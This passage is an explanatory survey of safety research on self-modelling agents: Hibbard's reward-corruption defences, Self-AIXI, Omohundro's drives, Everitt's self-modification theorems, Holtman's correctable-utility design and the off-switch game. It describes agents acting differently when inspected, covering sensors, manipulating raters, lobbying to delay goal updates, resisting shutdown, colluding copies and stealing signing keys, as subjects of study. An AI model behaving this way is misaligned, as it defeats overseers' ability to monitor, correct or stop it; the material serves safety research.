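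Now suppose the agent can distinguish inspected tasks from ordinary ones with 90 per cent accuracy. When a task looks ordinary, the chance of an inspection is only about 3.6 per cent, and the shortcut is worth about 7.9. If the agent maximised this value, it would take the shortcut in 90 per cent of ordinary tasks but only 10 per cent of inspected ones, so the inspectors would greatly underestimate how often it takes the shortcut.

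SARSI would deliberately give an agent some of this knowledge. Its scale of self-awareness includes understanding the roles of owners, evaluators and other authorities. This helps the agent find the right person to ask for permission, but also lets it model who is checking its work. Yang's safeguards include hiding the final tests and giving the language model only the parts of the agent's self-model that a task requires. Engineers could therefore tell the language model how often the agent succeeds at a type of job without revealing when the next evaluation will be.

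The separation would be hard to maintain. SARSI updates its competence estimates only from verified results, so an agent that could read its record after every job could see which jobs had been verified and look for what they had in common. Updating the record in large batches would make those jobs harder to identify.

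## Hibbard's self-modelling agents and the corruption of reward

An agent that learns how people check its work may also learn how its score is produced, and raise the score without doing the work. Between 2011 and 2015, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed a mathematical design for an agent that would have no reason to do this. The agent has a utility function and a model of itself, and it learns its model of the world from experience. The design is a set of equations that no real computer could solve exactly, so any working version would have to approximate them.

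### Clean the room or cover the camera

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to replace its own observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises their argument for a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward contained in its latest observation. Suppose the box can always supply the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns an average of r, which is less than 1. If the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, then

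value of using the box ≥ P

value of leaving it alone ≤ rP + (1 − P)

As the agent explores, it can become almost certain that the box exists, and using the box then has the higher value. With r at 0.92, this happens once P exceeds about 0.93.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations. They also reach it for agents that try to predict their observations, because the box's output is easy to predict. An agent that seeks unpredictable observations would not consistently use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

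Suppose a cleaning robot can either clean a room or cover its camera. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone has already cleaned the room, and the robot succeeds in cleaning a dirty room 90 per cent of the time. A covered camera produces a black picture with no dirt in it.

| Action | Chance that the picture shows no dirt | Chance that the room is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.92 | 0.92 |
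| Cover the camera | 1 | 0.2 |

If the robot's utility is 1 whenever the picture shows no dirt, it covers the camera. This utility function is observation-based.

Hibbard proposes a model-based utility function instead. The agent learns a model q of its environment and uses its history h of actions and observations to infer what state the environment is in. Its utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

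where the sum runs over every sequence of hidden states z that could have produced the history, P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence, and u<sub>q</sub>(h, z) is its utility. If a clean room is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, covering the camera is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Cleaning is worth 0.92, so the robot cleans.

This defence works only if the robot's self-model describes its sensors correctly, including the fact that a covered camera shows no dirt whatever the state of the room. If the model treated every picture as accurate, the robot would conclude from a black picture that the room was clean, and covering the camera would again be worth 1.

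### What Hibbard's examples show

Hibbard's two worked examples show how an agent could learn such a fact. In one, a hidden variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value, and it can also overwrite its own observation. During a training period, it finds that the earlier value comes back when it stops overwriting, so something outside its observation must have stored that value.

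If the agent keeps watching, it can be sure of three in four predictions and has an even chance of getting the fourth right, for an average utility of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it does not overwrite them. In the other example, the agent has to infer a variable that it never observes directly, and it is right 99 per cent of the time if it watches and 50 per cent if it does not.

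In both cases, the agent values accurate observations because it needs them to choose well. The incentive disappears in a perfectly predictable environment, where an agent with a correct model has nothing more to learn from observing. Hibbard expects this to matter little in practice because the real world is partly random. But the argument is also weaker for any fact the agent can already predict well enough for its purposes.

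Hibbard states that the paper argues by example and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. The examples have only a few true-or-false variables, and the utility function identifies the relevant one with a phrase such as "the environment variable that is observed". The designers must assume that this phrase will match exactly one variable in whatever model the agent learns. In a learned model of a house, a phrase such as "the room is clean" might match several variables or none.

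### When a network decides what is clean

In designs with learned perception, a neural network would probably do this matching. Suppose the robot can spread a white sheet over the dirty floor, and the network assigns the covered floor a 0.99 probability of being clean. The robot's next action depends on how the designers use that number.

If the robot treats the network's number as evidence about the floor, a good enough model can correct for the network's errors. The robot can learn that the network outputs "clean" for a sheet whether or not there is dirt underneath. Spreading the sheet then leaves its estimate of the chance that the room is clean at 0.2, so the robot sweeps instead.

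If the designers have instead defined a clean room as one that the network scores highly, the robot has no false belief to correct. Even if it predicts perfectly that the dirt will remain under the sheet, using the sheet still scores 0.99, compared with at most 0.92 for cleaning. The robot has not touched its camera but, as with the occupied parking stand, has chosen an option that the network misjudges.

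In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) accepts that errors in an agent's world model cause errors in a model-based utility function. He gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. Model-based utility removes one motive for tampering with sensors, but it does not ensure that the model or the goal definition is correct.

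### A component that learns but cannot act

Another difficulty is that an agent whose utility function is defined by a learned model must learn the model before it can have the utility function. The agent might do harm if it acted while still learning. If designers gave it an early, inaccurate utility function and planned to improve the function later, the agent might also calculate that it should stop them.

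Hibbard's answer is to divide the work into two stages. In the first, a component called π<sub>model</sub> observes the world and produces a model, but takes no other action. It chooses

λ(h) = argmax<sub>q</sub> P(h | q) × ρ(q)

It picks the program q that maximises the product of the probability that q would produce the observed history h and the program's prior probability ρ(q), which is higher for shorter programs.

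Hibbard's earlier paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, gives an example of the first number. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would produce the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin would produce them with probability 0.125. In that paper, ρ(q) falls by a factor of four with every extra bit of length, so if the fair-coin program is one bit shorter, π<sub>model</sub> selects it. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1s, the 0.8 program gives the data a probability more than 200 million times higher than the fair-coin program does, which far outweighs its extra length.

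π<sub>model</sub> needs examples of actions to predict their effects. Hibbard would have many separate "surrogate" agents supply these examples. Each would talk to only one person, so that none could build a model of society as a whole. When the designers judge the model accurate enough, they define the utility function from it and start a second agent, which, unlike π<sub>model</sub>, does act.

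Hibbard proves that π<sub>model</sub> will report its model accurately. The history is already complete when the component starts its calculation, so the report cannot improve the score by changing the history. The component also never predicts the effects of its report. The proof covers the equation, not the computer that runs it. However, this part of the design is simple enough that engineers could check some of it, for example that the program has no output except the report.

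The surrogates are harder to justify. The earlier paper describes them as safe agents of human-level ability, so the plan for building a safe agent assumes that many already exist. Their conversations would also provide few examples of what the second agent might do, such as running a factory or redesigning its own hardware. The model could be wrong about the actions that matter most even if it were accurate for everything the surrogates tried, much as TaxiNet was least accurate near the edges of the taxiway.

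### Why limited computing power requires a self-model

The second agent could choose its actions by looking ahead. The standard equations are

v(h) = u(h) + γ × max<sub>a</sub> v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ<sub>o</sub> ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

The value of a history is its utility now plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the average value of the histories that might follow, weighted by the probability of each observation o. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

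As with other planners that look far ahead, a real agent can only approximate this. The approximation causes a problem when the agent considers improving itself. Suppose the cleaning robot could install a second processor, which would help it make better decisions. To calculate that benefit by looking ahead, the robot would have to work out in real time, with only one processor, what it would decide with two. The equations also cannot represent damage to the robot's own computer, because they assume the computer will keep calculating as before.

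Hibbard therefore has the agent learn the value of its actions from its own record. For each past action, taken at step i, it calculates the utility that followed up to the present step t:

past value of action i = Σ γ<sup>j−i</sup> × u(h<sub>j</sub>) / (1 − γ<sup>t−i+1</sup>)

The sum runs over every step j from i to t. The division adjusts for recent actions having had less time to produce results. If γ is 0.9 and utility has been 0.6 for three steps, the sum is 1.626 and the past value is 1.626 / 0.271 = 6, which equals the discounted sum of a utility of 0.6 at every step forever.

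The agent then applies the same learning rule λ as before, but to a history of its actions and their past values. The resulting program is its self-model. It predicts how likely each value r is to follow a possible next action a, and the agent takes the action with the highest

v(a) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | a) × r

Suppose the self-model predicts that installing a second processor would lead to a value of 6, 7 or 8, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Installing it then has an expected value of 7.1. If ordinary cleaning has an expected value of 6.4, the robot installs the processor without simulating the decisions it would make with it. Hibbard compares this with chess, where a researcher found an approximate relationship between how far ahead a program searches and how well it plays. Programmers can use that relationship to predict the strength of an improved program before anyone builds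 it.

To give the agent the necessary experience, the designers would at first force it to make improvements, suffer damage and protect itself, and only later let it choose such actions. This training cannot teach the agent about damage it would not survive, and it would also give the agent practice in self-protection.

The design also allows the agent to choose an action at random, which protects it against a rival with more computing power that might learn to predict it. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every round, but one who chooses at random wins half of them on average.

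The self-modelling agent looks no further ahead than its next action, so it produces no plan to read. Like Garnelo and colleagues' game-playing prototype, it learns values for actions, but these come from a program that may be far more complicated than a set of tables. An engineer could see that the second processor is worth 7.1 without knowing whether the gain comes from better cleaning.

### Changing the people who give the ratings

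Hibbard doubts that people can write down their values as rules, and would instead use the agent's learned world model to define the utility function. This model contains simulated people, and the agent asks each of them to rate a possible future from 0 to 1. In the basic version, utility is the average of these ratings.

This gives the agent another way to corrupt its reward. It could leave its sensors alone and change the people. Suppose its owner would give these ratings:

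| Future | Rating by the owner as she is now | Rating by the owner as she would be then |
|---|---|---|
| The robot tidies the house | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The robot drugs the owner and leaves the mess | 0.05 | 1.0 |

If a robot scores each possible future by the rating its owner would give while living in it, the robot will drug her to raise that rating. Model-based utility does not prevent this, because the drugged owner really would be satisfied and the robot is not deceiving itself.

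Hibbard's solution is a utility function with three arguments, each of them a history:

u(h<sub>m</sub>, h<sub>x</sub>, h′)

The agent learns its world model from h<sub>m</sub>. People as they were at the end of h<sub>x</sub> rate the future h′. If h<sub>x</sub> ends in the present, a simulation of today's owner explores a simulated future in which the owner is drugged and rates it 0.05, so the robot tidies the house.

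If the agent left dead people out of the average rating, it could raise the average by killing the dissatisfied, so Hibbard counts each dead person's rating as 0. He also keeps the list of raters fixed while the agent compares futures, so that it gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

### The filter

The values of a fixed set of raters become outdated. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he wants the agent to serve people's values as they develop. His self-modelling agent therefore scores each past action, taken at step i, using ratings from people as they were at step i − 1, just before the action, so the self-model learns from newer raters as time passes.

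But a change in people could then raise the scores of all the actions that followed it. To remove this incentive, Hibbard compares two ratings of the same stretch of history:

δ(n) = past value as rated by people at step n − past value as rated by people at step i − 1

Here n is any step from i to the present. If δ(n) is positive, people came to rate the same events more highly after the action than they would have before it. Hibbard offers three possible conditions, and the designers have to choose one:

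1. δ(n) is never above 0.
2. The sum of all the δ(n) is no more than 0.
3. The sum is no more than 0 when each δ(n) is multiplied by the number of steps from i − 1 to n, so that later changes count for more.

If an action fails the chosen condition, the agent records its value as 0. The conditions can disagree, as these invented cases show:

| δ at the first three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
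|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.2, −0.2 | Fails | Passes (−0.1) | Passes (−0.7) |
| −0.5, 0.1, 0.3 | Fails | Passes (−0.1) | Fails (0.6) |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Fails | Fails (0.6) | Fails (1.4) |

The middle row might describe a slow manipulation that people resent at first and then come to like. Condition 2 would allow it.

The bottom row could describe a manipulation that works steadily or, equally, a good music teacher whose pupils value the lessons more each month. The filter cannot distinguish between them because it measures only how much the ratings changed. Hibbard expects advanced AI to improve people's education and thereby change their values. Under any of his conditions, the agent would record a value of 0 for lessons that made people think better of what had happened since.

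The measure also counts everything that happens after an action as an effect of that action. If people became more cheerful because a war had ended, an ordinary afternoon of cleaning shortly beforehand could fail by this measure.

A more serious weakness is that the filter needs ratings from after the action, so it works only on past actions. The agent relies on its self-model to predict whether the filter would reject a new action. If the agent thinks of a way to influence people that resembles nothing in its record, the self-model may predict a high value, and the filter will correct the record only after the harm is done.

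### Hibbard's own assessment

Hibbard calls the complexity of his proposal a weakness. He lists eight separate parts and says that a proposal this complex is likely to contain errors. He considers the prospects of proving its ethical properties "very low". A real agent has to approximate its equations, its hardware is open to attack, and anything it proves about the world depends on a model that may be wrong. He would try to estimate and reduce the probability of failure rather than rely on proof. For instance, the designers might delay starting the second agent until the estimated error in its model fell below a set limit.

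He also proposes testing agents in a simulated world built from the learned model. People would explore the simulated future on a screen, as they would a digital globe. An agent that understood its situation might offer to work for the people watching if they altered the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore requires each simulation to finish before anyone looks at it, so that any such offer would come too late to help the agent. He sees a greater risk in the human users, who might be tempted to release an agent for their own benefit.

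Such a test is more likely to reveal a mistaken goal than a mistaken model, because the simulation would contain the model's mistakes. If the cleaning robot's simulated future were full of white sheets, someone would probably notice. But if the model omitted that two cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed, the simulation would show the family unharmed after the robot mixed them.

### Agents that predict their own actions

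Later work treats self-prediction with more mathematical rigour, though for idealised agents. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and searches all possible futures for the best action.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, replace most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, considers many policies that might describe its own behaviour, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. It chooses the action with the highest

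Q(h, a) = Σ<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>ν</sub> ω(π | h) × w(ν | h) × Q<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup>(h, a)

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π, w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν, and the last term is the value of taking action a in ν and then following π. The agent picks the best next action, assuming it will later behave as it predicts.

Suppose the cleaning robot can buy detergent, which is worth 10 if the robot later uses it and −2 if it doesn't. The robot gives a weight of 0.7 to a policy of cleaning regularly and 0.3 to one of rarely cleaning, so buying detergent has an expected value of 6.4. Hiring a cleaner is worth 8 under either policy, so the robot hires one. Later it cleans another room, which had a probability of 0.9 under the regular policy and 0.1 under the other. This raises the weight of the regular policy to about 0.95 and the expected value of buying detergent to about 9.5,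 so the robot buys it.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks towards zero over time. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The true environment is among those the agent considers.
- The agent's own policy is among the policies it considers.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Its expected shortfall from the best possible value after the worst next action must be less than 1/γ times its expected shortfall after the action it really takes. With γ at 0.9, that is about 1.11 times.

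They conjecture that the last assumption holds except in unusual cases, but do not prove it. Their main theorem does not state this assumption, although its proof relies on an earlier theorem that requires it. They also tested a simplified Self-AIXI against a simplified AIXI in five small environments, and Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions in the original proof unjustified and offers a version of Self-AIXI that avoids them by sometimes acting at random. With probability 1 − τ, the agent takes the action it considers best, and otherwise it picks any action with equal probability. The guarantee is weaker, since the agent only has to perform within a small margin ε of the best possible. The random actions are also a safety problem. With τ at 0.05 and ten possible actions, the agent would pick any given action at random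 about five times in 1,000 steps, even if that action were disastrous. Catt and colleagues mention earlier research showing that agents meeting certain stricter standards of optimality are sure to destroy themselves eventually.

The assumption that the agent's own policy is on its list is hard to satisfy. If an agent considers every computable policy, its own policy is not computable and so is missing from the list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. The paper applies this approach to Self-AIXI, both in computable environments and in environments that use the oracle.

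### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its agent considers whole "universes" that include the agent, so its own actions can be evidence about everything else.

This matters most when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other agent does, refusing pays more, so an agent that treats the two choices as independent refuses. Now suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p:

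EU(cooperate) = 3p

EU(refuse) = 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when p is above about 0.71. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. The same reasoning could defeat a safety measure in which one copy of an AI system checks another's work, because each copy could expect the other to overlook its faults.

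Meulemans and colleagues' main result is that such agents end up close to a state in which each one's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, although their beliefs about actions that nobody takes may still be wrong. The result requires the "grain of truth" property, meaning that the true universe, including the agent itself, is among those the agent considers. They use reflective oracles to construct idealised agents with this property. A robot with limited memory could not list every possible universe, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its self-model.

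Better self-prediction does not solve the problem that Ring and Orseau described. Self-AIXI, like AIXI, receives its reward as part of each observation. If it could collect the maximum reward by covering its camera, it would have the same incentive as AIXI to do so, and an accurate self-model would predict that the agent would leave the cover on.

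## Stopping or correcting an agent that can foresee the correction

An agent that can predict its own future can also predict that someone will switch it off or change its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that most advanced agents would try to prevent both. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. Other researchers have since worked out when the argument holds and designed utility maximisers that people could still correct.

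### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess-playing robot. Like the doorway robot, it has reason to avoid shutdown, because it could no longer play chess, and it would try to stop a person who came to unplug it.

The same reasoning applies to a change of goals. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and expects to deliver another 1,000 parcels, but its owners intend to reprogram it to mop floors. Its current utility function assigns 0 to a future with clean floors and no parcels, so preventing the change is worth up to 1,000 points to the robot. It would value mopping after being reprogrammed, but it uses its current utility function to decide whether to resist.

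Omohundro also expects such agents to develop accurate self-models. A change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards, so a careless change could seriously set back its present goals. The agent therefore has reason to study itself and state its goals clearly before it changes anything. Forbidding it to alter its own code might not help, because it could build another program to do what its own code is not allowed to do.

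He lists three exceptions. An agent might change its utility function if the function itself rewards the change, if storing the function takes up too much memory, or if a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an enemy.

The argument depends on what the agent can represent and how far ahead it plans. ME, the agent in the five-place world, cannot represent the command that keeps it running, so it cannot plan to secure that command. A planner that looks three steps ahead will not act against a shutdown due next week. Both limits weaken as engineers improve the self-model and the search.

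### When a utility maximiser leaves itself unchanged

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. Its example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

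Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it plays one game per time step, a win is worth 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. It currently wins half its games, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. After the command, it would have no reason to choose good moves and would win one game in ten.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of using the command |
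|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will keep choosing moves as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting the moves it would really choose | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command, and the ignorant one has no preference, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent plays on. It chooses the action a with the highest

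Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ × V(h′, π′)]

where h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, and u is the agent's present utility function. V(h′, π′) is the value of what follows, again measured by u, if the agent then uses policy π′. The action may have changed that policy, and the formula takes this into account.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only changes that leave its choices equally good by its original utility function. Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, which is more useful for safety because designers cannot control which one the agent will find. It requires three conditions:

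- The agent evaluates every future with its present utility function.
- It correctly predicts how each change would affect its later choices.
- Its utility function and its predictions about the environment do not depend on whether it has modified itself.

An explicit planner can easily satisfy the first condition, and engineers can check this by reading the code that scores the plans. The second is harder to satisfy. A standard planner assumes that it will carry out whatever plan it finds, so it would predict no harm from overwriting its goals at step two of a ten-step plan, which makes it an ignorant agent. A realistic agent needs a self-model that predicts what it would do with the new goals. For the third, engineers can check the utility function for terms that reward or punish self-modification, but they also have to show that changes to the agent's program do not alter what it observes.

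The theorem does not make the agent easy to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the original utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix it. If designers intend the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also switch off any random exploration, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. An agent with a better self-model will do these things more reliably.

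The result also requires perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents with bounded rationality, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially. For example, if an agent repeatedly makes changes that look harmless but each reduce its performance by 1 per cent, it will have about 37 per cent of its original performance after 100 changes. A real planner uses shortcuts and an approximate model, so its rationality is bounded.

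### A goal that people can replace

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a design that aims to let people change an agent's goal while preserving its drive to protect its utility function. The design has two reward functions. The "payload" function defines the current goal, and authorised people can replace it through an input terminal. The "container" function stays the same for the agent's lifetime and requires the agent to use the payload function it received last.

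This arrangement alone would give the agent a reason to interfere. Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. At first, each petrol car earns it 2 points and each electric car earns 1. People later decide that they no longer want petrol cars, and upload a function that gives −2 for each petrol car and still 1 for each electric one. The agent has three possible actions in each time step:

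- Build 10 petrol cars.
- Build 10 electric cars.
- Build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying people to delay the update.

Without lobbying, the update comes after the sixth step. In one simulation, each act of lobbying delayed the decision by 0.2 steps, and one act was enough to postpone the update until after the seventh step. The agent lobbied once, in step six. It earned 18 points in that step and 20 from petrol cars in the next, for a total of 36 with the second step's points multiplied by 0.9. Without lobbying, it would have earned 20 and then 10, for a total of 29 on the same basis. When lobbying was much more effective, the agent prevented the update altogether.

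Changing the rewards could remove this incentive, but only if the designers got the numbers exactly right. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), varied the reward for electric cars after the change. At 1.5 points per car the agent lobbied for a delay, at 2 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for the change to come sooner. Nobody could choose the right number in advance for every update people might want.

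Holtman therefore uses a method from Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent calculates the correction itself when the update arrives. It works like this:

1. The terminal sends the agent the current payload function and the one from the previous time step. If they differ, an update has just occurred.
2. The agent calculates V<sub>old</sub>, the most it could expect to earn from then on if the old function stayed in force.
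3. It calculates V<sub>new</sub>, the most it could expect to earn under the new function.
4. It adds V<sub>old</sub> − V<sub>new</sub> to its reward, once. This is the balancing term.
5. It then chooses its actions by the new function.

Consider a shorter run of six steps with no discounting, in which the update comes after step three and one act of lobbying delays it by one step:

| | No lobbying | Lobbying once |
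|---|---|---|
| Points before the update | 60 | 78 |
| Points after the update | 30 | 20 |
| Total without the balancing term | 90 | 98 |
| Balancing term | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Total with the balancing term | 120 | 118 |

With the balancing term, the agent loses no utility from the update, and lobbying only wastes the resources for one petrol car. The agent still switches to electric cars after the update, because the balancing term is fixed by then and the agent can gain more utility only by following the new function. In Holtman's 25-step simulations, the agent with this term built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, however effective lobbying was.

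### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves two safety properties. First, the agent always takes the same action as an agent whose current payload function would never change. Second, it is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal, so it acts identically in two worlds that differ only in when the update will come or who will send it.

The proofs assume that the terminal correctly reports the previous function. The proof of indifference also assumes that the copy of the signal inside the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Neither of the proved properties guarantees a good outcome. If people change their minds and upload the petrol-car function again, the agent will go back to petrol cars.

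An agent that is indifferent to the signals can still have reasons to manipulate people. In a second toy world, people who see the factory still making petrol cars after an update conclude that it is faulty and disable the petrol machinery. The agent obeys the update, so this never happens, but to calculate V<sub>old</sub> it has to imagine a future in which it ignores the update and people disable the machinery. This lowers V<sub>old</sub>, so the balancing term no longer fully compensates the agent, and delaying the real update becomes worthwhile. The agent lobbied when each act of lobbying delayed the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, but not when lobbying was weaker or stronger.

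The most powerful agents did not lobby, which Holtman finds encouraging. But they refrained because, in the imagined future, they could hold off the people who wanted to disable the machinery. Designers would have to know how persuasive a real agent was to tell whether it fell in the dangerous range.

The drive that Omohundro described now helps to protect the safety layer, because removing the balancing term usually lowers the score given by the container function. A large enough bribe can still overcome this protection. In a simulation from the earlier paper, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars to delete the term. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6. With an added penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. Holtman warns against making the penalty too large, because the agent might then devote a lot of resources to protection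 from giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who made even a barely credible threat to alter its function.

### Adding the layer to a learned model

The simulated agents know exactly how their world works. A real agent would have to learn this, and Holtman describes how to build the layer around a learned world model. That model could be a neural network or something easier for people to interpret.

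The agent estimates the state of the world, such as the position of a gripper or the number of cars built, by assigning a probability to each possible value. It updates these probabilities from its sensors. A learning program uses the agent's records to predict the next estimate from the current one and an action. A separate part of the model predicts the terminal's signals. The agent then calculates V<sub>old</sub> and V<sub>new</sub> over the same fixed number of future steps.

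The model handles the terminal separately, so it satisfies the assumptions behind the proofs by construction. This makes the agent indifferent to future updates from the moment it is switched on, even if it has learned almost nothing. By contrast, an agent that must learn not to break vases will probably make mistakes at first, because it does not yet know what breaks them.

This is a limited advantage for a design with learned perception, because an agent that is indifferent to updates may still blow up the building if it mispredicts the effect of a faster production process.

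### Planning as if nothing will change

The balancing term makes the agent plan as if its current goal will last forever, even when it knows an update is coming. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government office that keeps awarding subsidies under an old policy until the new one takes effect.

In one simulation, the agent can stop production for a step to build machinery that raises its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. It loses 20 points by stopping and gains an extra 12 for each step it uses the machinery, so it makes up the loss after two steps of use. The agent builds the machinery in step six, immediately before the update, and never uses it.

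The blindness also affects maintenance. In another simulation, the electric-car machinery will break after the update unless the agent services it in step three. An agent without the balancing term foresees that it will need the machinery and services it. Holtman's agent, which has the term, does neither, and after the breakdown it has nothing useful to do. Holtman fixes this by penalising the agent 10,000 points if it loses its ability to make electric cars. But this fix requires the designers to know which abilities people will want later. Holtman suggests adding penalties based on a wide range of possible goals, which people could adjust through the terminal.

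*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a stranger side effect. The agent's reward function is data stored in the world, so another machine could read it. The paper's proof assumes that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent's computer contains. Holtman could not complete the proof without this assumption, and he asked what an agent could gain by making it false.

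The agent could sabotage itself by building a device that slows electric-car production whenever it detects an agent containing only the new function. The real agent contains the full container function, so the device would never slow it down. But the device would reduce V<sub>new</sub>, which is the value for a hypothetical agent with only the new function. In the six-step example, suppose the device reduces V<sub>new</sub> from 30 to 10 and takes almost no resources to build. The agent still earns 30 after the update, but its balancing term rises from 30 to 50, so it gains 20 points by building the device.

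Holtman gives a more complicated balancing term that does not need the assumption. In the learning design's world model, the signal in the agent's computer cannot directly affect anything else, so the agent cannot represent a device that reads the signal. As with ME and the user's command, the agent is safe in this respect because of a gap in its model.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

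Holtman's agent is certain of its current goal. Designers can instead make an agent uncertain of its goal, so that a person's decision to stop it gives the agent useful information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot and the person have the same utility, but the robot does not know exactly what the person wants.

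Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Then

EU(act) = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If the person knows the true value, they allow the action when it is good and stop the robot when it is bad. Switching off is worth 0, so

EU(defer) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better for the robot by 4.8, the expected loss that the person prevents, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

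This advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. If the action is good with probability q, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, then

EU(defer) = 10q(1 − e) − 12(1 − q)e

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
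| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.92 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.49 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the robot gives the action a probability of q = 0.6 of being good, deferring is better as long as the person errs less than about 44 per cent of the time. At q = 0.95, the limit is about 6 per cent. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing from deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone who sometimes errs.

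If the robot's certainty is justified, ignoring a mistaken person does no harm in this example. The danger is a robot that is certain and wrong, because it ignores the person when it most needs correction. If the true probability is 0.6 and the robot believes it is 1, it acts and earns an average of 1.2, whereas deferring to a knowledgeable person would earn 6. Learning can produce such a robot, because more data may make it confident before its model is accurate.

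Holtman suggests the two methods could complement each other if the uncertainty stays stable as the agent learns. His own layer does not require the agent to believe the person is right. If people order a shutdown for a bad reason, the balancing term still removes the agent's incentive to prevent the order.

### A misread stop signal

Holtman allows for terminals that take spoken instructions. Suppose a terminal uses a neural network to recognise the word "stop", and the network misses it one time in 50. Each time it does, the payload function stays the same and the agent keeps building cars. Both safety properties still hold, because they concern the signal that reaches the agent's computer.

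Indifference also means that the agent has no built-in reason to repair the microphone. It might even take the terminal apart for useful components, since the proof does not show that it is indifferent to those. Holtman says that any real version would need additional measures against this risk.

One of his proposed designs replaces the stop signal with a digitally signed message that people regularly send to permit the agent to continue. The agent treats silence as an order to stop, so a lost message causes an unnecessary stop instead of a missed one. Checking the signature requires no learned perception, and engineers could verify the code that does it as ordinary software, as they could with permissions held outside a language-model agent. The agent could still steal the signing key, so people would have to make that very hard.

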